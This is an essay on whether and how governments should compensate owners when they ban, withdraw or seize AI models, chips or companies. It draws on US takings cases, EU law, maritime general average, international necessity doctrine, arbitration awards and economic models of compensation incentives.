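The law professor Ilya Somin argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that taking half of the firms' shares would be an obvious taking, because shares are private property and a partial taking is still a taking. He notes that Jean Loretto won her case even though the cable box she objected to occupied only a small part of her roof. Sanders calls his plan a one-time tax, but Somin replies that by this reasoning a government could seize half of anyone's house and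 call it a tax.

Somin seems right about the plan as Sanders describes it, because it would give the government control of the companies, not just revenue. A tax that companies could pay in cash, or in shares without votes, would be a harder case. He also answers the argument about collective knowledge fairly well. Nearly everything people make depends on what others discovered before them, and a novelist whose work a company used illegally should be able to sue, since giving the company's shares to the government would not repay her.

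Somin does not object to restricting dangerous uses of AI, and the law distinguishes most sharply between restricting a use and taking ownership. Suppose a company's shares are worth $1 trillion in total. If a justified ban on its best model halves their price, the shareholders lose $500 billion and may well receive nothing. If the government instead takes half of the shares, the shareholders lose the same amount, but the government has to compensate them. A government that cared only about cost would therefore choose the ban. The ban is probably also better for safety, because it directly stops the dangerous use, whereas a government that owned half the company would profit from continuing it.

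### Withdrawal in Europe

The European Union has the kind of statutory procedure that Anthropic asked for, but the procedure includes no compensation scheme. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can make the provider restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider that disobeys up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

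A company could sue the EU for damages if the Commission had seriously broken the law, but it would have much less chance if the Commission had acted lawfully. The leading case on lawful conduct is FIAMM (2008). The World Trade Organization had found that the EU's import rules for bananas broke trade agreements, and it allowed the United States to retaliate with heavy duties on other European goods. Two Italian companies, one selling batteries and the other spectacle cases, had to pay these duties. They asked the EU to compensate them even if it had acted lawfully.

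The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, refused, holding that EU law did not recognise a general liability for lawful legislation, even when the loss was unusual and fell on only a few companies. This seems harsh, because the companies were as innocent as the owner of the restaurant next to the mail bomb. The court did leave open that a measure might create liability if it damaged the very substance of the right to property in an intolerable way, perhaps because it provided no compensation. A company's market share would not count as property for this purpose.

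An order to withdraw one model is an administrative decision, not legislation, so FIAMM does not strictly settle the matter. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires fair compensation when authorities deprive people of their possessions, though it allows authorities to regulate how people use them. A temporary withdrawal would almost certainly count as regulating use, while an order to delete the weights looks more like a deprivation.

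Even then, the company might get nothing. In Booker Aquaculture (2003), Scottish fish farmers had to destroy or slaughter their stock after outbreaks of infectious disease, and the same court held that EU law did not entitle them to compensation. It reasoned partly that disease is an ordinary risk of fish farming, and that the farmers could still sell some fish that had reached market size and looked healthy. A developer whose model had proved dangerous would be in much the same position, but one who lost a sound model only because the Commission could not yet tell that it was sound would have a better argument for the possibility of compensation that FIAMM left open.

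## Who should pay, whom, and how much?

Suppose a government justifiably destroys $100 million of AI chips to keep a dangerous model from running on them, and the chips' owner had nothing to do with the model. Most people who think the owner deserves compensation will assume the government should pay it. Feinberg's backpacker both did the damage and benefited from it, but when a government acts, one group may give the order, another may benefit, and a third may have caused the danger.

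### Those who act and those who benefit

On the compensation thesis, the state that gives the order has to pay because it infringed the owner's right. But a state gets its money from taxpayers, who are usually also the people it was protecting, so it often makes no practical difference whether they pay because the state infringed the right or because it protected them.

Whether the actor or the beneficiaries should pay would matter if California halted a training run that endangered the whole country. Californians would owe the entire cost if the actor should pay, but only about a ninth of it if the beneficiaries should, since about one American in nine lives in California. In the second case, Congress should cover the rest.

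The best-known statement of the second principle comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A company building eleven boats for the Navy defaulted, and the government took ten unfinished hulls and the leftover materials, as the contract allowed. Unpaid suppliers held liens on the hulls, which let them claim the hulls as security for their money. Nobody can enforce a lien against federal property, so the liens became useless. Justice Black held that the government had taken the liens and had to pay for them. He said the Fifth Amendment stops the government from making a few people bear burdens that "in all fairness and justice, should be borne by the public as a whole". Three justices dissented, arguing that the government had only used a contract to acquire some boats.

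Black's sentence leaves open which burdens the public should bear. It applies well to the owner of the innocent chips, who is like the suppliers except that the public receives safety instead of boats. A developer whose own model is the danger could also quote it, but the public could reply that keeping the model from hurting people was always the developer's burden.

If those who benefit should pay, a government also has a good reason to borrow the money. Today's children will help repay the debt as adults, and they have at least as much to gain from avoiding a catastrophe as their parents do.

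### Sharing the loss as shipowners do

General average, the maritime rule that Surocco's opponents mentioned in San Francisco, charges everyone whose property was saved. The *York-Antwerp Rules 2016* (2016) apply it when someone intentionally and reasonably sacrifices property to save a ship and its cargo from a common danger. Suppose a ship worth $40 million is carrying three cargoes, and the captain throws the smallest overboard in a storm. Everything else arrives safely. The total at stake was $100 million and the loss is $10 million, so everyone bears 10 per cent:

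| Property | Value at stake | Share of the loss | Result for its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | $40 million | $4 million | Pays $4 million |
| First cargo | $30 million | $3 million | Pays $3 million |
| Second cargo | $20 million | $2 million | Pays $2 million |
| Cargo thrown overboard | $10 million | $1 million | Receives $9 million |

The owner of the lost cargo has to bear a share of the loss too. If the others reimbursed him in full, he would be the only one who lost nothing.

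Suppose a government destroys $100 billion of chips to avert a disaster that threatened $500 trillion of property. Each owner would bear a loss of 0.02 per cent of their property's value, so a family with $100,000 would pay $20, and the chip owners would get back all but $20 million. General average therefore comes very close to full compensation when a danger threatens nearly everyone.

Some details of the rules suit AI surprisingly well. They exclude losses from delay and from missing a market, so a chip owner would receive the value of the chips but nothing for customers lost in the meantime. Someone whose fault caused the emergency can claim a contribution, but the others can still sue him for the fault. A careless developer could therefore be paid for its chips and then owe far more in damages. The rules also give nothing for jettisoned cargo that was not carried according to the custom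 of the trade, which is a bit like Nozick's refusal to compensate people for unusually dangerous activities.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. An AI catastrophe would mainly threaten lives, and ship passengers contribute nothing for having theirs saved. A levy on property alone would in effect be a small wealth tax. That may be a fair way to raise the money, but not because rich people's lives were in more danger. Shipowners and merchants have also agreed to share their losses, whereas nobody has signed a similar agreement for AI. The shipping rules are not a treaty and apply only when people write them into contracts, according to CMI (2016), the association of maritime lawyers that updates them.

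### Charging the industry

A government could instead charge the companies that created the danger. It might tax every large training run and use the money to pay bystanders whose chips it had to destroy. American law does something similar for nuclear power. If an accident costs more than the damaged reactor's insurance covers, the operators of the other reactors must contribute. Keating's idea of fairness supports such a tax, because the companies hope to profit from their runs and would otherwise leave other people with part of the cost.

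Identifying which companies created the danger is harder. If five developers train similar models and only one model turns out to be dangerous, a tax on all five makes the other four pay for a danger they may have worked hard to avoid. Those four would have less reason to object if the government closed only the developer of the dangerous model, because they would probably gain its customers. The government would also have to collect the tax in advance, since a developer that has just lost its only product may have no money left.

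If one developer's carelessness made the order necessary, that developer should bear its own loss, since there is little point in taxing it to fund its own compensation. The money should go to people such as the landlord of the data centre.

### Do other countries owe a share?

A halt ordered by the US government could protect people in other countries as much as Americans. If the halt cost American companies $200 billion and countries divided that cost by population, the United States would pay about $8 billion, since it has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If they divided it by economic output, the United States would pay about $50 billion, since it produces about a quarter of the world's output. No general rule of international law requires other countries to pay the rest.

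They would also have good reason to refuse, because American companies had put their citizens at risk without asking, and most of those citizens would never have seen any of the profits.

Taiwan and the Netherlands could make a better case for help. The most advanced AI chips come mostly from the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If a treaty ended production of these chips and machines everywhere, much of the loss would fall on these two places, which have about 40 million people between them and haven't trained many of the most powerful models.

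International payments of this kind have worked before, but not reliably. Since 1991, a fund under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, has given poorer countries more than $3 billion to help them stop using harmful chemicals. Both the payers and the recipients had joined the treaty. Ecuador instead asked for donations. In 2007 it offered to leave the oil under a national park in the ground if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half of what it expected to earn from the oil. It gave up in 2013, having received roughly $13 million.

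### When a state pleads necessity

States can also act as the backpacker did. The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out when necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation to another state. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Suppose a country breaks a treaty by seizing chips that belong to its neighbour's government, because a dangerous model is about to spread to them. If necessity excuses the seizure, the seizure is not wrongful.

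But the state may still have to pay, because under Article 27(b) a plea of necessity does not settle whether it owes compensation for "any material loss" it caused. Without this provision, a state could protect itself and leave an innocent neighbour to bear the cost. The article does not specify when compensation is due or how much, and leaves the states to agree on both.

If the seizure was wrongful, the country would owe more. The United Nations edition of the articles explains that a state must make full reparation for a wrongful act, restoring as far as possible the situation that would have existed without it. Full reparation covers moral damage, such as an affront to the other state's dignity, while Article 27(b) mentions only material loss. This difference is close to Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right.

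Hungary pleaded necessity for abandoning its part of a dam project on the Danube, but acknowledged that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea succeeded. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected the plea, partly because Hungary had helped to bring about the situation. A government that pleaded necessity after encouraging an AI race might lose for the same reason.

Private companies can't usually bring claims under these articles, but many treaties let foreign investors take a state to arbitration. Arbitrators have disagreed about whether a state that acted out of necessity must still compensate investors. After Argentina's economic collapse in 2001, two American investors in its gas industry brought similar claims. The tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) rejected the plea of necessity and added that Argentina would have owed compensation even if the plea had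 succeeded. The tribunal in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) accepted the plea for about seventeen months and left the investors to bear their losses from those months.

Investors have generally done badly when they challenged genuine safety bans. Methanex, a Canadian company, made an ingredient of a petrol additive that California banned because it was getting into drinking water. The company claimed about $970 million from the United States and lost in 2005. The arbitrators held that a government owes nothing for a non-discriminatory regulation that serves a public purpose and follows due process, unless it has specifically promised the investor not to regulate. Philip Morris lost a claim against Uruguay in 2016 over large health warnings on cigarette packets. But in 2000 a tribunal ordered Costa Rica to pay $16 million for land it had expropriated from a mostly American-owned company to create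 a nature reserve. The arbitrators thought the good purpose made no difference to what Costa Rica owed.

A foreign owner of an AI company would therefore have a much better claim if a government seized the company's chips than if it banned the company's model. The exception for promises could also make it harder for a government to rely on Methanex if it had guaranteed stable rules to attract a data centre.

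### Who would receive the money?

Several people may claim the same payment. Suppose the destroyed chips were worth $1 billion, and their owner had borrowed $600 million from a bank with the chips as security. In *Armstrong*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a right like the bank's as property, so the bank should receive up to $600 million and the owner the rest. A developer that rented the chips would probably get nothing for them.

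Shareholders lose money as well, but compensating the company also compensates them. If a company with 100 million shares loses $1 billion and then receives $1 billion, each share should regain the $10 it lost. A separate payment to the shareholders would compensate them twice. However, the money might not reach the people who suffered the loss. Someone who sold her shares at a reduced price the day after the order gets nothing, while the buyer profits when the government pays.

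Employees and customers would usually get nothing under the Takings Clause, because Black accepted that the government need not pay for "consequential" losses. Some of them may have a better moral claim than the shareholders. According to Chapman, the philosopher Robert Goodin thinks compensation should protect the plans people have built around their expectations, while Elizabeth Anderson thinks it should also meet basic needs and promote autonomy. On either view, a technician who moved her family to work at a data centre deserves more help than a pension fund that keeps 1 per cent of its money in the company. A well-known AI researcher who can find another job within a week has a weaker claim than the technician, even though his salary was much larger.

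### Four possible bills for one company

Suppose a company paid $1.5 billion for chips that it could now sell for $1 billion. It has spent another $800 million on staff, data and electricity for an unfinished model. Investors value the whole company at $12 billion. The government then destroys the chips and forbids the model, and the company's value falls to $2 billion. Renting ordinary computers and moving its staff to other work will cost it $150 million. What it receives depends heavily on what we measure:

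| Measure | What it covers | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the company's market value | Everything investors hoped for | $10 billion |
| Money spent | The chips at cost and the work on the model | $2.3 billion |
| Market value of the chips | What a buyer would have paid for them | $1 billion |
| Nozick's disadvantage | The cost of becoming an ordinary company | $150 million |

If an American court found a taking of the chips, it would probably award their market value, $1 billion. Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, call market value a practical compromise. It is often below the lowest price the owner would have accepted in a voluntary sale, but nobody can observe that price, and owners would exaggerate it if they were allowed to name it.

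Market value is a good basis for compensation when the property is chips, but a poor one when it is something unique, such as model weights. Miceli and Segerson describe a case in which the government kept some of Lee Harvey Oswald's possessions as evidence after President Kennedy's assassination. A court first awarded Oswald's widow $3,000, based on the price of similar objects. An appeals court raised this to more than $17,000 because the connection with the crime had made the possessions more valuable. By the same reasoning, a model might be worth more because it was unusually good at attacking computers. It would be perverse to pay the developer extra for the ability that made the model too dangerous to keep, so a court should at least ignore what criminals would have bid for it.

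Reimbursing the money spent would protect people who relied on the old rules without paying them for gains they only hoped for. But it would reward waste, because a rival that had spent twice as much on an equally good model would receive twice the payment. In this example, it would also cover the $500 million of value that the chips had lost before the government acted.

Nozick's measure gives the smallest payment. That seems reasonable for a developer whose own run was risky, but it is much too little for someone who only owned the chips that another company's model was about to use. Nozick did not design the principle for such owners.

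### Should a hopeful share price count?

The $10 billion fall in the company's value is a real loss to investors, but part of the original price may have reflected a bet that the government would not intervene.

Suppose another company will be worth $20 billion if it stays unrestricted and $5 billion if it is restricted. Investors who see a 40 per cent chance of restriction and expect no compensation will pay about $14 billion for it, which is 60 per cent of $20 billion plus 40 per cent of $5 billion. If the restriction comes and the government pays them $9 billion to restore the old price, it compensates them for a risk for which they had already received a $6 billion discount.

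If investors expected the government to compensate them for any fall in the share price, they would pay about $20 billion from the start, and the government would owe them $15 billion. So we can't use the share price to work out what the government should pay, because the price depends partly on what investors expect the government to pay.

Goodin's view partly supports the investors, since people make plans around prices. Someone who bought shares before anybody had thought of restricting AI got no discount for that risk. But the share price is also higher because the company can endanger other people without paying for it. A factory that is allowed to dump its waste into a river is worth more than one that has to clean it first, yet few people would expect the town to pay the difference when it stops the dumping. If our company had to insure against a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10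 trillion of harm, a fair premium would be $10 billion, most of the $14 billion that investors were willing to pay.

### Two shares in Anthropic

A government that wanted control of a company might not have to buy all of it. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, considers a company with 100 million ordinary shares worth $2 each. Taking all the shares would cost the government about $200 million, but taking 51 per cent would give it control for $102 million.

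Anthropic's planned structure could make it even cheaper for the government to take control. A trust will hold a single Class T share that lets it appoint most of the board, and a company controlled by the founders will hold a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. Neither share carries a claim to Anthropic's profits or assets. Porcaro argues that the government could seize just these two shares and run the company, perhaps for far less than the $1.4 trillion at which Anthropic hopes to go public. Sanders's plan, by contrast, would take half of the stock.

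The government would have to pay for the two shares, as Porcaro accepts, because control of Anthropic is worth something, though it is hard to say how much. American courts normally base compensation on the owner's loss, not the government's gain. The trust and the founders would lose no income from these shares, but if the shares could lawfully be sold, a buyer might pay an enormous sum for the power to choose the board of a $1.4 trillion company.

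The ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, though these might be worth much less under a government that put safety before profit. Porcaro thinks they would have a surprisingly weak claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may pursue its stated purpose even when that doesn't maximise returns, and the company has warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests. The shareholders could cite *Armstrong*, where the government had to pay for liens on boats because its acquisition of the boats made the liens worthless. But those liens had lost all their value, while Anthropic's shares would keep some as long as the company stayed in business.

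Porcaro admits that the plan is legally novel, that shareholders would sue and that engineers might leave. If it worked, the amount the government owed would depend mostly on how Anthropic had separated voting rights from rights to profits. Anthropic's shareholders could lose hundreds of billions of dollars and receive nothing, while shareholders in a company with ordinary stock would be paid for the shares the government took.

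### Would compensation encourage dangerous projects?

Compensation also affects what people build. Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984), in *The Taking of Land*, showed that full compensation can lead owners to invest too much. They found that paying owners nothing, unlike paying them in full, is efficient if the government's decision does not depend on what they do with their land.

Suppose a project costs $100 million and will return $150 million, but there is a 40 per cent chance that the government will have to ban it after the company has spent the money. If banned, it is worth nothing to anyone. The expected return is 60 per cent of $150 million, or $90 million, so the project wastes $10 million on average. Without compensation, a sensible company won't build it. If the government promises to pay the full $150 million after a ban, the company gets $150 million whatever happens and builds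 it. Even a promise to refund the $100 million cost would raise the company's expected return to $130 million.

The promise works like free insurance. *Uncompensated Takings* reports that several prominent scholars would abolish compensation and let owners buy insurance from private companies. In this example, a fair premium would be 40 per cent of $150 million, or $60 million. The project would then cost $160 million and return $150 million, so the company would drop it. But private insurance may not be available for AI, because one ban could affect every developer at once and bankrupt the insurer.

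The example so far treats the 40 per cent chance of a ban as fixed, but a developer can often reduce it. Suppose $10 million of safety work would cut the chance to 10 per cent. Without compensation, the developer would spend $110 million for an expected return of $135 million, so it would do the safety work and build the project. If it were promised full compensation, it would make $40 million with the safety work and $50 million without it, so it would skip the work. This is a serious argument against promising full compensation to AI developers.

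This argument against compensation is much weaker for ordinary property. Chapman quotes the legal scholar Saul Levmore's point that a government that takes food without paying will soon have none, because farmers will stop planting. We want farmers to keep planting, and we probably want people to keep building data centres for weather forecasts, but we don't want anyone to start projects that the government will probably have to stop.

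Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes this result, arguing that the compensation rule makes no difference to how much landowners invest. Withholding compensation can also make owners invest too much because, as Miceli and Segerson point out, a government is less likely to take land that has become very valuable. An owner who expects too little compensation may therefore build more to protect himself. An AI company might similarly try to become so important to hospitals and banks that no government would dare to switch off its model.

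One solution that Miceli and Segerson discuss is to pay owners in full if they invested sensibly and nothing if they invested too much. With a 40 per cent chance of a ban, the company should not have built the project, so it gets nothing. With a 20 per cent chance, the expected return would be $120 million, so building was reasonable and the company gets the full $150 million if the ban comes. But a court would have to decide, years later, how likely the ban had looked when the company invested. A fixed date might be a workable substitute. The government could announce that it will pay only for chips bought before that date, which would protect people who relied on the old rules without encouraging anyone to buy more.

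### Paying to keep governments careful

The usual reply to Blume and colleagues, from Epstein, is that a government that never has to pay will restrict too much. Miceli and Segerson, who call this problem "fiscal illusion", propose that the government pay in full when a restriction costs more than it is worth, and nothing otherwise. This would discourage officials from imposing bad restrictions and give owners a reason to expect good ones.

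Under this rule, a company that conceded a restriction was worth its cost would get nothing. That is efficient, but it doesn't answer Black's concern about fairness. The rule also relies on courts to recognise bad restrictions. If no catastrophe happens and the government says it prevented one, judges may find it very hard to tell whether the restriction was necessary.

### Buying consent

Compensation might also make a justified restriction possible. A company that stands to lose $10 billion has good reason to spend hundreds of millions on lobbyists and lawyers, and a two-year delay could be disastrous. Some people who want to stop the development of more powerful AI have proposed dismantling the whole supply chain for advanced chips, including the factories. Governments could buy out the companies involved, and could also buy back unrecorded chips, perhaps at well above the market price.

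The buyback is the easier part to defend. An owner who has hidden twenty chips in a basement won't hand them in for nothing, and searching every basement would be expensive and intrusive. If the chips are worth $31,000 each, paying him double for all twenty would cost $1.24 million. A high price would be a mistake while the factories were still running, because people would buy new chips just to sell them to the government, but it makes more sense once production has stopped.

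Buying out whole companies would cost far more. Anthropic's target valuation alone is about a fifth of what the American government spends in a year. If the buyout were purely voluntary and the government had already bought four of the five leading AI companies, the fifth would have hardly any competition, and its owners could demand almost any price. Miceli and Segerson describe the same problem with roads, where one landowner who refuses to sell can hold up the entire route. So the government would need the power to compel a sale, even if it hoped never to use it.

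A buyout, like the payment to Britain's slave owners, may exceed what is owed and still be worthwhile if the alternative is no restriction. But a government that can pass the restriction without the company's support doesn't need to buy its consent, and should pay only if it has another reason to.
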